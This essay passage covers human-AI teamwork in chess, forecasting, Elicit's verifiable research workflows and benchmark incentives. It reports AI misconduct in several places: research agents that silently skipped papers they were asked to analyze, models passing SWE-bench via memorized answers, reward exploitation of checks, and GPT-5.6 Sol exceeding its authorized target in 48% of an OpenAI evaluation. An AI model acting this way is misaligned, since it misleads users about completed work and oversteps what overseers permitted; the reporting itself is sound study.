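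People helped by preparing openings, comparing engines whose evaluations differed and choosing which lines to analyze more deeply. They also used up time and made mistakes. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* lists games from 2014 in which someone entered the wrong move, and one in which a player short of time resigned, wrongly thinking they had blundered. In another game, a player trusted the engines too much and missed a win because several of them rated the position as a draw. A person might have added something in that position, since one of those engines, Houdini, took 80 minutes in a later test to rank the winning move first.

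Gwern dates the change to about 2007, when human slips began to decide more games. The 2014 results suggest this is a little early, since people were still roughly breaking even. The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) reports that a human-led team won the tournament. However, about 83% of the field were centaurs, so one of them would probably have won even if centaurs had no advantage.

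In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use engines. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes winning the world championship with a score of only two wins above even, one of them due to a clerical error. In 2017, Edwards could still prepare moves that the engines of the time had missed. By the championship final, the main hope of winning was a very long plan that engines couldn't foresee. In one game, Edwards spent 37 moves coaxing an opponent's pawn forward, then found that the next stage would take over 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. The rules allow a draw after 50 such moves, and the game was eventually drawn.

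In many correspondence chess tournaments, around 98% of games are drawn (Nickel, 2025, *Not all draws are the same*). People may still improve the analysis, but with so many draws it hardly shows in the results. To separate the players, one tournament is trying a system in which, if a game is drawn, a side with more material gets 3 points and the other gets 1.

### Players who learned from the machines

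Programs that no longer benefited from human help still helped people play better. Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to evaluate 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. The players made significantly better decisions after such programs appeared. They also tried more new moves, and these were better than earlier novelties. The professionals were playing each other without assistance, so they must have learned something they could use alone.

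The pattern in chess is less dramatic. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, analyzed 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found mostly steady improvement over four decades. Only the youngest top players improved markedly in the late 1990s, when strong engines and the internet became widely available. The neural-network engines of the late 2010s had not yet made a significant difference to the best players. They also cite a study that found that in the 1980s, West German players, who had access to chess computers, improved more than Soviet players, who did not. The countries differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that even weak chess computers could help players improve.

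Top chess players now use engines to look for moves that will surprise their opponents. TechSpot reports that Hikaru Nakamura chose a theoretically weaker opening in a 2024 game because opponents had studied it less. Both the engine's evaluation and knowledge of what an opponent is likely to have prepared are useful in making that choice.

Such a role survives because ordinary tournaments ban assistance and spectators want to watch people. Most work has no such rule. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) gives Gwern's estimate that human-computer teams were useful for barely a decade in chess and at most a year in Go. A commenter objected that you can't generalize from games with fixed rules and no hidden information. Gwern answered that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen had been happy to generalize from chess when it seemed to show that the partnership would last. That is a fair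 complaint about them, but the objection still stands, because the goal of a chess game is the same for everyone and the machine can see the whole board.

### AI forecasters with their own money

Prediction markets let people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported claims from people who build AI forecasters. One claimed to have turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, one of the largest prediction markets. Another claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. The article's author believes them. But founders with large losses have less reason to mention them at a conference, so these stories are poor evidence of how the average AI trader does.

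A trader's expected profit on a contract is

$$p - m - c$$

where *p* is the true probability of the event, *m* is the price and *c* is the cost of trading. If an event has a 46% chance and the contract costs 40 cents, the average profit before costs is 6 cents. A forecaster that always agrees with the market earns nothing, however accurate it is, though it might be very useful to someone whose question has no market. The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an interview with Dan Schwarz, chief executive of the forecasting company FutureSearch, makes a similar distinction between forecasting skill and trading profit.

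A program that forecasts no better than a person can still make far more money in prediction markets by working faster, which closely matches Gwern's argument about speed. According to Astral Codex Ten, people need hours to find a mispriced market and hours more to analyze it, and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. Suppose each opportunity is worth $100. Someone who finds five a week makes $500, while a program that finds 300 makes $30,000. FutureSearch describes scanning about 3,500 open events on Kalshi, screening out unsuitable ones and assigning six research agents to each remaining question.

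The profits are also limited. The founder who reported making $2 million did not expect to do so again, because the program had already taken most of the easy money and similar programs were starting to compete for the rest. If this continues, much of the benefit will go to people who read the prices for free. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* counts 2,821 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket that track risks such as wars and bank failures, and names energy traders and shipping companies as clear beneficiaries of the markets on the 2026 Iran war.

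For most other people, the benefit is harder to see. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* discusses a market that gave Iran's supreme leader a 20% chance of losing power by the end of the month. It calls the number helpful for putting the news in context, but sees no sign that having such numbers has revolutionized society.

### Consulting an AI forecaster

Evidence about people who ask AI forecasters for advice is mostly anecdotal. In the July article, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten asked FutureSearch's system how likely a new project was to halve the rate of colds by 2040. The system answered 7% after five minutes, at a cost of $8. A system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on the wording. A team of human superforecasters could have taken weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

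The author then asked about a US-China treaty to slow AI development, a cause that allies were spending heavily to promote. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen gave it 2.2%. The author decided that the question was probably too unusual for the systems to judge well, but admitted that it looked bad to reject the first forecast that really challenged their views. The decision may have been sensible, since no one has tested these systems on long-term political questions, and a 1% chance can be worth pursuing if success would be valuable enough. But a person who can always find a reason to set a forecast aside will get little from better forecasts.

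After reading a draft of the article, FutureSearch added a feature that forecasts the causal effect of a choice. This may be what decision-makers need, but nobody can grade its forecasts as directly as a bet on a market.

### When a person improves the machine's answer

Experiments show that AI can make people better forecasters. Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) gave 991 people forecasting questions and a chatbot. Those with an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo were about a quarter more accurate than those with a weaker model that didn't give forecasts, even when the researchers had instructed the stronger assistant to be overconfident. The experiment doesn't show that people improved on the assistant's own forecasts.

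Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined both questions in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both partners where people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. Combinations did worse than the better partner on decisions, while the results for creating content were more promising. Most of the systems in those experiments were much weaker than today's, so the averages describe the past, but there is a general reason why the results depended on who was better alone.

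Suppose a person and an AI system each estimate a probability, and neither is consistently too high or too low. Let *σ<sub>H</sub>* and *σ<sub>A</sub>* be the typical sizes of their errors and *ρ* the correlation between those errors. The best weight to give the person's estimate in an average is

$$w_H = \frac{\sigma_A^2 - \rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_H}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_H^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_H}$$

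If the AI is typically off by 10 percentage points, the person by 20, and their errors are independent, the best weighted average gives the person's estimate a weight of 20%. The combined error is then 8.9 points, better than the AI alone. Weighting both estimates equally would raise it to 11.2, worse than the AI alone. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the person's estimate is zero.

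A less accurate person can therefore still help if their mistakes differ from the machine's and they know how much to defer. Both conditions become harder to meet as the machine improves. A more accurate machine leaves fewer errors to correct, and a person who starts by reading its research is likely to share those errors. People can also give their own view too much weight, as clinicians at Penda Health did with many of the tool's red alerts.

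Forecasting may now be about where chess was in 2014. Humans took the top two places in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and bots, and Preseen's system came third. By 20 August, bots held first place and four other top-ten places in the summer edition. De Neufville sees these tournaments more as exhibitions than strict tests, and notes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. Some of the "human" entries are therefore partly the work of AI.

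The partnership between people and AI could last longer in forecasting than it did in chess. In an article that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance sets a limit that people have nearly reached. If they are right, human and AI errors will stay close in size, and a person with different information will keep substantial weight in a combined forecast. If AI forecasters keep improving at their recent rate, there could be strong evidence against that prediction within a year or two.

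### What favors the person and what favors the agent

Law and custom can keep a person in charge after a machine becomes more accurate. Only a voter may cast a vote, and a chess player who consults an engine in an ordinary tournament will be disqualified. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents. But a person with the authority to decide can still make few of the decisions. Gwern cites military drone programs, where a shortage of pilots and pressure to act quickly may reduce human control to routine approval. Requiring someone to approve each decision helps their judgment only if they have the time and ability to disagree.

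Private information gives people less of an advantage over forecasting systems than it seems. Someone choosing whether to marry knows much more about the relationship than a forecasting system does, but Astral Codex Ten imagines a system that reads the couple's messages and estimates their chance of divorce. The advantage shrinks as the person shares more files. But even a system with perfect forecasts would need to know which outcome the person prefers. The article suggests that an AI should describe what the country might look like under each candidate and discuss with people which version they would rather live in, instead of telling them how to vote. People may form that preference only while thinking about the options, in which case they can't state it at the start.

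In a prediction market, nobody needs to tell a program what to value, since every trader is trying to make money. Computers can also place bets easily. Poor judgment was almost the only thing that kept earlier programs from trading profitably on political news, so autonomous traders could follow quickly once forecasts improved. Research may be similar, because the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested ran experiments well but judged ideas badly. Training them with a reward that improved their judgment would improve work they can already do alone.

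In a rural clinic, by contrast, a language model with better judgment still could not examine a child or give an injection, so for now most of the benefit has to come through the nurse who decides on treatment. A shopkeeper who has to persuade suppliers and move stock is somewhere in between, because software can do the ordering but not the whole job. In both cases, the person's advantage depends partly on what machines cannot yet do, so better robots or wider access to business systems would reduce it even if the machines' advice never improved.

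## Elicit and the conversion of open questions into checkable steps

Elicit, the company that grew out of Ought, makes research software for questions that have no answer key. The software breaks each question into steps that a person or a computer can check, so nobody has to grade the whole answer at once. If Greenblatt is right that much of software agents' lead comes from the tests they run while working, research tools could gain from similar checks even without a better training reward. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Elicit's chief executive, makes a similar argument in the company's April 2026 investor update, where he calls easier verification the key requirement for getting large amounts of work out of models.

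Health economics is the field that has suited Elicit best so far. Drug companies have to show that a medicine is worth its price, partly by documenting the burden of the disease, meaning how many people have it and what it costs patients, relatives and health services. This work is valuable, but it is hard to check how well anyone is doing it.

### From a question to a table of evidence

*AI for Rapid Data Extraction* describes how Elicit and the company Oxford PharmaGenesis tested Elicit's software on a question about the burden of motor neuron disease, which gradually paralyzes people. The software looked for studies of how common the disease is, what it costs and how it affects caregivers. No official total will ever settle the question, partly because relatives do so much of the care unpaid.

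Elicit starts by splitting a task into smaller ones (task decomposition). In Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, based on an October 2025 talk, Stuhlmüller shows an early version that first prompts the user to specify which sources and outcomes matter, then generates a plan for searching, extracting data and combining the results. The table applies this approach to motor neuron disease, with invented details.

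| Step | What Elicit might do | How someone can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Set the scope | Include unpaid care and leave out studies from before 2010 | Read the criteria and edit them |
| Search | Look for papers on the disease and its costs | Run the same keyword search again |
| Screen | Exclude a paper that covers only drug side effects | Read the reason and the supporting quotation |
| Extract | Record 45 hours of unpaid care a week | Open the sentence or table that contains the figure |
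| Combine | Estimate the yearly cost per patient | Redo the calculation without one of the studies |

A plan like this is useful only if the software carries it out. In a June 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*, Stuhlmüller describes asking research agents to analyze about 100 papers on the risks of a type of cancer drug. When his team asked how many papers they had analyzed, models reported that they had not done all 100. He blames training that rewards the finished report, since someone reading only the report would not have noticed the omission. Elicit's agent instead writes a short program in a special-purpose language, and the software applies each step to every paper. Co-founder Jungwon Byun says this gives the 9,999th document the same treatment as the fifth. The program guarantees that each step happens, though a model can still do a step badly.

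### Sources, single claims and consistency

Elicit links each extracted figure to the passage, table or chart it came from. If the software records 45 hours of care a week and the paper gives 45 hours a month, a reader can find the mistake in seconds. The link doesn't help a reader find a relevant paper that the search missed.

Factored verification automates part of this checking. A model splits a summary into single claims and compares each one with the source. It collects any errors into a critique, and the model that wrote the summary uses the critique to revise its work. If no errors are found, the summary stays as it is, so the model doesn't change claims that were already right.

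Elicit's *Factored Verification* tested claim-by-claim checking of summaries written by models from 2023. The average number of invented claims in a summary of several papers fell from 0.84 to 0.46 for GPT-4 and from 1.55 to 0.95 for Claude 2. When GPT-4 instead critiqued its whole summary at once and revised it, the number rose by 37%. This is good evidence that splitting the summary mattered, since extra checking alone increased the errors. But GPT-4 overestimated the number of errors by about 50%, and in a small sample, people at first missed more than half of the real ones.

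Consistency checks test whether a set of claims can all be true. If a country has 5,000 patients who cost £40,000 each, the total should be £200 million, so a report that gives £500 million must contain a mistake or count something extra. A related check changes an assumption to see whether the conclusion still holds. Elicit's *BioDecisionBench* gives an example from cancer treatment. Several studies had suggested that patients live longer if they receive immunotherapy earlier in the day, but Elicit's agent found that the effect disappeared when the cutoff for "early" moved from 3:48 p.m. to 3:18 p.m. At least 13 randomized trials of the idea were planned, probably at a cost of tens of millions of dollars.

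Stuhlmüller thinks models need such checks because their answers are easily swayed. A model might estimate a 30% chance that a clinical trial will fail, then raise the estimate as soon as someone mentions the average failure rate. An expert would usually have considered that rate already.

### Rewarding the steps

Process supervision, Ought's early remedy, can guide how people use a model as well as how they train it. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), a paper from Ought, notes that real-world uses were still rare. The best-known early experiments were in mathematics. OpenAI's *Improving Mathematical Reasoning With Process Supervision* (2023) reported that rewarding each correct step worked better than rewarding only the correct final answer. It also trained the model to reason in ways that people endorse. But paying people to label every step is expensive, so researchers looked for automatic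 labels. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*, from 2024, has a model finish the solution many times from a given step and counts how often it succeeds:

$$v(s_t) = \frac{\text{completions from step } t \text{ that reach the correct answer}}{\text{all completions from step } t}$$

If six of eight completions succeed after the second step but only one of eight succeeds after the third, the value falls from 0.75 to 0.125, and the third step probably contains a mistake. A weak model may also fail after a good step, which makes the step look worse than it is. The paper therefore recommends relying more on high scores than on low ones.

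This method needs a known final answer, as does the step-by-step reward that Tao and colleagues used for document searches, so neither could score a step toward estimating the burden of motor neuron disease. Kim and nine co-authors (2026) check the steps more directly, because they are concerned that rewarding final answers can make those answers more accurate while making the written reasoning less accurate, complete or consistent. Their method first teaches a model to write its reasoning in a fixed format, so that a program can extract and check the intermediate claims. Training then rewards both these claims and the final prediction. A similar program could check whether a patient count matches the cited paper, but not whether that paper was the right one to cite.

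Stuhlmüller is cautious about using Elicit's checks as a training reward, because a model in training would exploit their gaps. Checks on a finished model can be useful even if they catch only some mistakes. Elicit does a little fine-tuning, mostly to make its software efficient at scale, and is not trying to train a model on the quality of its reasoning. Its approach therefore leaves the imbalance in training largely in place and tries to compensate when people use the model.

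He does suggest one experiment that could matter for training. A company could hide a model's forecast and ask whether the sources and hypotheses it considered were likely to lead to a good forecast. Elicit's *Planning is unsolved*, from May 2026, proposes the same standard for plans. A reward based on this standard could arrive in minutes instead of years. But somebody would first have to establish which ways of reasoning lead to good plans, and that requires seeing the outcomes of many plans.

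### How accurate the steps are

Researchers can test Elicit on systematic reviews, which try to find and combine all the studies on a question, because people have already done the same steps by hand. Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues compared it with Cochrane reviews, a respected medical series, in *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review* (November 2026). Half of these researchers work for Pfizer and half for Elicit.

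Outside researchers have run smaller tests of Elicit. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (Lau and Golder, 2025) used it to repeat the search and screening for four reviews. *Evaluating the AI Tool "Elicit" as a Semi-Automated Second Reviewer* (Hilkenmeier, Pelzer and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurately it extracted data from papers. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues) tested the accuracy of data extraction by both Elicit and ChatGPT.

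| Evaluation | Run by | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicit, early 2025 | Elicit | Relevant papers kept in screening (58 reviews) | 93.6% |
| Tang and colleagues | Pfizer and Elicit | Relevant studies found by the search (888 reviews) | 95.0% |
| Tang and colleagues | Pfizer and Elicit | Relevant papers kept after reading abstracts (108 reviews) | 96.9% |
| Tang and colleagues | Pfizer and Elicit | Accuracy of extracted data (28 reviews) | 95.6% |
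| Lau and Golder | Outside researchers | Relevant studies remaining after search and screening (4 reviews) | 39.5%, against 94.5% for the original reviews |
| Hilkenmeier and colleagues | Outside researchers | Accuracy of extracted data (602 data points) | 81.4%, against 86.7% for people |
| Helms Andersen and colleagues | Outside researchers | Precision and recall of extracted data | 88.8–92.2% for the two AI tools |

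The biggest disagreement is about how many relevant studies Elicit finds. Even before screening, its search found only about 56% of the relevant studies in Lau and Golder's four reviews, while Tang and colleagues report 95%. It missed 91 studies, 76 of which were in the database it searched. But it found 11 that the original reviewers had missed, and 42% of the papers it selected were relevant, compared with 8% for the original searches.

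Elicit has changed since Lau and Golder tested it in February and March 2025. At that time, it selected the 500 papers it ranked most relevant, a method they found less transparent and reproducible than an ordinary database search. It now gathers up to 40,000 papers and can run keyword searches that anyone can repeat. Tang and colleagues also tested it differently, using the title of each finished review as the search query, and they do not report how many irrelevant papers came back. An independent test of the current version would show how much of the improvement is real.

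Even accurate screening leaves work for people when relevant papers are rare. One of Lau and Golder's reviews, on breast reconstruction, started from 6,308 papers, of which 41 belonged in the review. At the error rates that Tang and colleagues found for abstracts, Elicit would keep about 40 of the 41, along with some 470 irrelevant papers. People would still have to read about 510 papers, though that is far fewer than 6,308.

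Extraction raises a similar problem of scale. Elicit reports that Oxford PharmaGenesis used its software to investigate 40 questions across 500 papers in under a week. If every question applied to every paper, that would make 20,000 answers, of which 880 would be wrong at 95.6% accuracy. Checking all 20,000 at 30 seconds each would take 167 hours. Hilkenmeier and colleagues found that whenever Elicit and a human reviewer had extracted the same information, it was correct. If this holds more widely, a second person would need to check only the disagreements, which should be at most about a third of the data at that study's error rates.

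Some information is harder to extract than the averages suggest. In *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues found that Elicit extracted at least as much as a person in half of the cases. But for the effects of a treatment, which are usually what a doctor or drug company most needs to know, 95% of its answers only partly matched the person's.

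None of these evaluations measured whether anyone made a better decision. BioDecisionBench comes closer, with 40 tasks based on 26 cases of poor reasoning in drug development. Elicit's agent scored 76.6%, compared with 68.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 66.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, two leading general models. A second model critiqued each of the agent's answers using guidance on common reasoning errors, and the first model then rewrote the answer. In preliminary results, the agent had no advantage over the other systems without this step.

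That is useful evidence that a separate critique can improve research reports. But Elicit designed both the benchmark and the guidance around similar reasoning errors, so the guidance may have prepared its agent for this particular test. Language models also graded the answers against written criteria, and nobody tested whether reading the reports would change a person's choices.

### Correct steps and wrong conclusions

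A report can pass every check and still depend on a choice that no check covers. Suppose a woman gave up a job that paid £30 an hour and now cares for her father 45 hours a week. Valuing her time at her old wage puts the cost of care at about £70,000 a year, while valuing it at the £15 an hour that a hired caregiver would charge puts it at about £35,000. A computer can verify either calculation, but someone has to decide which one better represents the burden of the disease.

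In the June interview, the host Nathan Labenz asked whether checks on small steps can add up to a conclusion people should trust. Stuhlmüller answered that checking many important properties of an answer is fairly tractable, but that reducing something like company strategy to parts a computer can fully verify is much harder. He finds models surprisingly useless for Elicit's own strategy. The company is trying to have models keep explicit records, such as causal diagrams and spreadsheets, so that separate answers rest on the same picture of the world. He describes this as unfinished research.

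Mistakes in choosing the steps can be harder to see than mistakes in carrying them out. In Elicit's early evaluation, half of the relevant papers it wrongly excluded were lost because the software had written bad screening criteria. Elicit says users will normally vet the criteria, and estimates that good ones would raise the share of relevant papers kept to about 96.4%. That improvement depends on users noticing when criteria are bad. For example, a rule that studies must report costs in money sounds reasonable for a review of economic burden, but software that applied it correctly would exclude studies that count only caregivers' hours.

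The user may also want a particular answer. Stuhlmüller acknowledges that health economics is in significant part about persuading authorities that a drug is worthwhile. A company could choose the studies that make a disease look most expensive and cite each one accurately. He suggests helping regulators too, so that both sides compete to reason well.

### Handing the steps to an agent

Once Elicit has turned part of a review into a well-defined step, an agent can take over that step. Elicit launched research agents in December 2025, saying they kept its systematic and transparent approach (Elicit, 2025). Its tools for finding papers and extracting data have since become skills that its Research Agent uses. A customer can approve instructions and a schedule once, and the agent looks for new evidence every week. Other programs can call Elicit directly, which is how Stuhlmüller does much of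 his own work with it.

In about 2022, a reader asked Ought whether Elicit might speed up AI development or help careless organizations. Ought replied that it expected the benefits to outweigh these harms, because the tool would improve research on AI risks and encourage developers to supervise reasoning instead of results. Ought also said that it would favor safety researchers and that, as a non-profit, it had no obligation to make a commercial product. The last point no longer applies, since Elicit is now a company with investors.

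Elicit distinguishes between models that plan well and models that help people plan. *Planning is unsolved* argues that longer tasks will force agents to become better planners, but that people may not benefit as much without tools made for them. One Elicit prototype simulates many ways a clinical trial could unfold, with different enrollment and dropout rates, and looks for futures in which the plan fails.

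Elicit has seen a similar gap in its own work. It has had the most success automating software engineering, where a system now completes 30 to 50 changes a week without human help. Stuhlmüller has two AI systems for planning his week. He hates the fully automatic one and uses the one that works through the decisions with him.

### What organizations will pay for

Tools for hard-to-check questions are also hard to sell. In the April update, Stuhlmüller observes that organizations like to buy things with "clean measurable payoffs". A buyer who can't tell whether a tool improves decisions has the same problem as a developer who can't score those decisions. Elicit has responded by starting where the evidence is fairly concrete, and it reported agreements with about 30% of the 20 largest drug companies.

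Those customers can measure some benefits easily. Byun says Elicit mostly replaces their spending on outside services, and the company advertises systematic reviews in 80% less time. Elicit gives the example of a clinical director who finishes literature research in days instead of weeks. Her employer can put a price on the time saved without knowing whether she designed a better vaccine trial.

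## Benchmarks and what developers choose to improve

AI developers, like Elicit's customers, favor what they can measure. They rely heavily on benchmarks to choose what to improve, and the most prominent benchmarks test a model working alone. If developers work hardest on what benchmarks measure, judgment-support tools could fall behind even when a company knows how to train them.

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, describes two ways a good metric speeds up progress. The main one is that systems can learn from the metric automatically, as AlphaGo did by playing itself. The other is that developers adopt the metric as a target. A test that takes a month is too slow to use as a training reward, but a company could still run it before each release and publish the result. The shortage of tests for decision support is therefore a separate problem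 from the shortage of rewards, and it may be easier to fix.

### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench appeared in 2023, with problems from 12 open-source programs and the pass-or-fail scoring described earlier. Many of the problems were faulty. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three engineers to a problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the score became a standard figure in announcements of leading models. It was convenient to report because it was a single percentage that anyone could compare across companies, and producing it required no human participants.

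A common fault in the original SWE-bench problems was a description too vague to have a single right answer. In a real project, a programmer would ask the person who reported the bug what they meant. A model taking SWE-bench has nobody to ask, so it made sense to remove these problems. But this also removed some of the cases where talking to a person would have helped most. A company guided by the score would see no benefit from an assistant that asks good questions.

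The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its o3 model didn't reliably solve and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. That is 16% of the full set, well above Epoch AI's estimate of 5–10%. In one case, the tests required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned.

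If all 82 problems were impossible, a perfect model would score about 84%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning used knowledge of a later version of the program, which included the feature that the tests required. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of some problems or their published solutions, so scores probably rose partly because the models had seen the answers.

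OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found less of this contamination. Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on that test and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%, according to CodingFleet, which reproduces figures from Anthropic's June 2026 launch of Fable 5. In November, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gave more prominence to FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a patch is good enough to merge into a real project and on which Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%. Coding now has a benchmark closer to the standard that METR's maintainers applied.

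### What four launches reported

The table counts the capability benchmarks named in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and in coverage of three other launches. The coverage comes from CodingFleet for Fable 5, Franzen and Vonk's *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (2026) for Fable 5.2, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) for GPT-6.2. A benchmark with two scores in the same launch counts once.

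| Launch in 2026 | Benchmarks named | Model works alone | Measures how well people do with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 8 of 14 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (November) | 6 | 5 | 0 |

Newsroom America doesn't describe the content of LifeVal, the remaining GPT-6.2 benchmark. Several of the others involve work that people pay for. The Remote Labor Index, for example, uses the kind of jobs that clients give to freelancers, and Anthropic's score on it rose from 17.9% with Fable 5.1 to 41.3% with Fable 5.2. But a test like this grades the finished job and doesn't measure whether it helped the client make a better decision.

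Vonk points out that Anthropic made all the measurements for Fable 5.2 itself. Companies also choose which results to publish, so launch tables are better evidence of what they want customers to notice than of everything they work on. Companies do describe the experience of working with a model when they launch it, but mostly through testimony. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the models communicated more clearly, but gives no score for this. Franzen suggests that engineering teams measure how often someone has to step in and redirect the agent. That is useful to know, but less human involvement always scores better by that measure.

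System cards concentrate on danger. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced people who might cause harm. Companies therefore already consider how much more people who might make weapons could do with a model than without one. A test of decision support would make the same comparison for doctors or shopkeepers.

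### Neglected abilities and the cheap format

Mineault and colleagues examined 37 benchmarks from the launches of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025. They classified each benchmark by the least explored ability it tests, using a scheme with three groups: abilities AI has largely mastered, such as understanding language; abilities with partial progress, such as planning; and abilities researchers have rarely explored, such as empathy and self-reflection. Almost all the benchmarks fell into the partial-progress group.

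Developers therefore did not mainly test abilities that models had already mastered, but few of their benchmarks covered rarely explored abilities. The two clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, which has puzzles whose rules the model must discover, and τ²-bench, which tests how well a model cooperates with customers who need support. The paper does find a skew toward mastered abilities in large brain-imaging datasets, which concentrate on vision and language.

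The analysis shows that benchmarks rarely test some abilities a good adviser needs, such as working out what a client believes or noticing its own mistakes. It doesn't show that they ignore decision-making, which the scheme puts in the middle group. A language model did the classifying, though Mineault and colleagues repeated it 50 times to check whether the labels were stable.

Cost helps explain the pattern. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual benchmark as a set of text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that an expert can finish in several hours. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, recalls that it used to be almost too easy to write a benchmark on which models initially scored zero. Older models could also do so little useful work that simple stand-ins for it probably seemed good enough.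 Models now master such tests quickly, and the alternatives take more time and money.

Many of the alternatives still leave people out. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, an AI system has to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. Tom Adamczewski, the main engineer on the project, guesses that AI doubled the speed of the work. AI can also help researchers prepare a study with human participants, but the participants still need time to read, think and decide. Progress in AI may therefore increase the supply of automatic benchmarks faster than the supply of tests that include people.

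Epoch AI suggests borrowing from fields where people already judge each other's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants' solutions. Advice might be graded similarly. Medical schools already examine students by having them interview actors who play patients, and the examiners could grade a chatbot the same way.

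### Benchmarks, revenue and automated research

Mineault and colleagues argue that developers optimize commercial models against the tests they publish, so these tests influence progress most directly. They don't test this claim, and companies have at least two other reasons to concentrate on coding agents that don't depend on benchmarks such as SWE-bench. First, coding agents earn money. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that its coding agent, Claude Code, had reached $1 billion in annualized revenue. Second, AI research involves a lot of programming. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

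Interest in coding seems to have come first, since GitHub Copilot was on sale before SWE-bench appeared. But Copilot began by suggesting code to a programmer, while SWE-bench scores repairs made without a programmer's help, so the benchmark may have influenced the form of coding AI more than the decision to work on code. When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended another test of the same kind, so it's impossible to tell from this episode what would have happened without such a test.

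ARC-AGI is better evidence that a benchmark can attract effort by itself, because solving abstract puzzles earns almost no revenue. OpenAI still made GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 one of the model's headline results. But models improved greatly in general over the same period, and the puzzles can be scored automatically, so they also suit reinforcement learning.

Developers sometimes prioritize a problem because of an incident and build a test for it afterward. OpenAI drew on an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face to build an evaluation of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In its announcement, OpenAI told customers they could "delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment", presenting better judgment as a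 reason to let the model do more work unsupervised.

These explanations make different predictions. If revenue matters most, advice should improve quickly wherever customers will pay for it, even without a good benchmark. If companies mostly want to automate research, the skills that research needs should improve fastest. If benchmarks matter most, a skill should improve faster after someone publishes a good test of it.

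A foundation could check the last prediction by choosing 20 neglected skills and writing two tests for each. It would publish one test for each of ten skills, chosen at random, and keep all the others private. Two years later, it could use the private tests to compare progress on the two groups of skills. The private tests are necessary because models can learn the answers to public ones, as they did with SWE-bench. Companies' budgets from before and after a benchmark appeared would be more direct evidence, but companies rarely publish them in enough detail.

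### Testing people and AI together

In 2025, Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson proposed "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI systems solve tasks together. The score measures their joint performance, so it depends on whether people can understand the model's output as well as on whether that output is correct.

Such a test needs many people. If they make the right decision 50% of the time with one model and 55% with another, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is approximately

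$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.50(0.50) + 0.55(0.45)}{(0.55-0.50)^2} \approx 1{,}560$$

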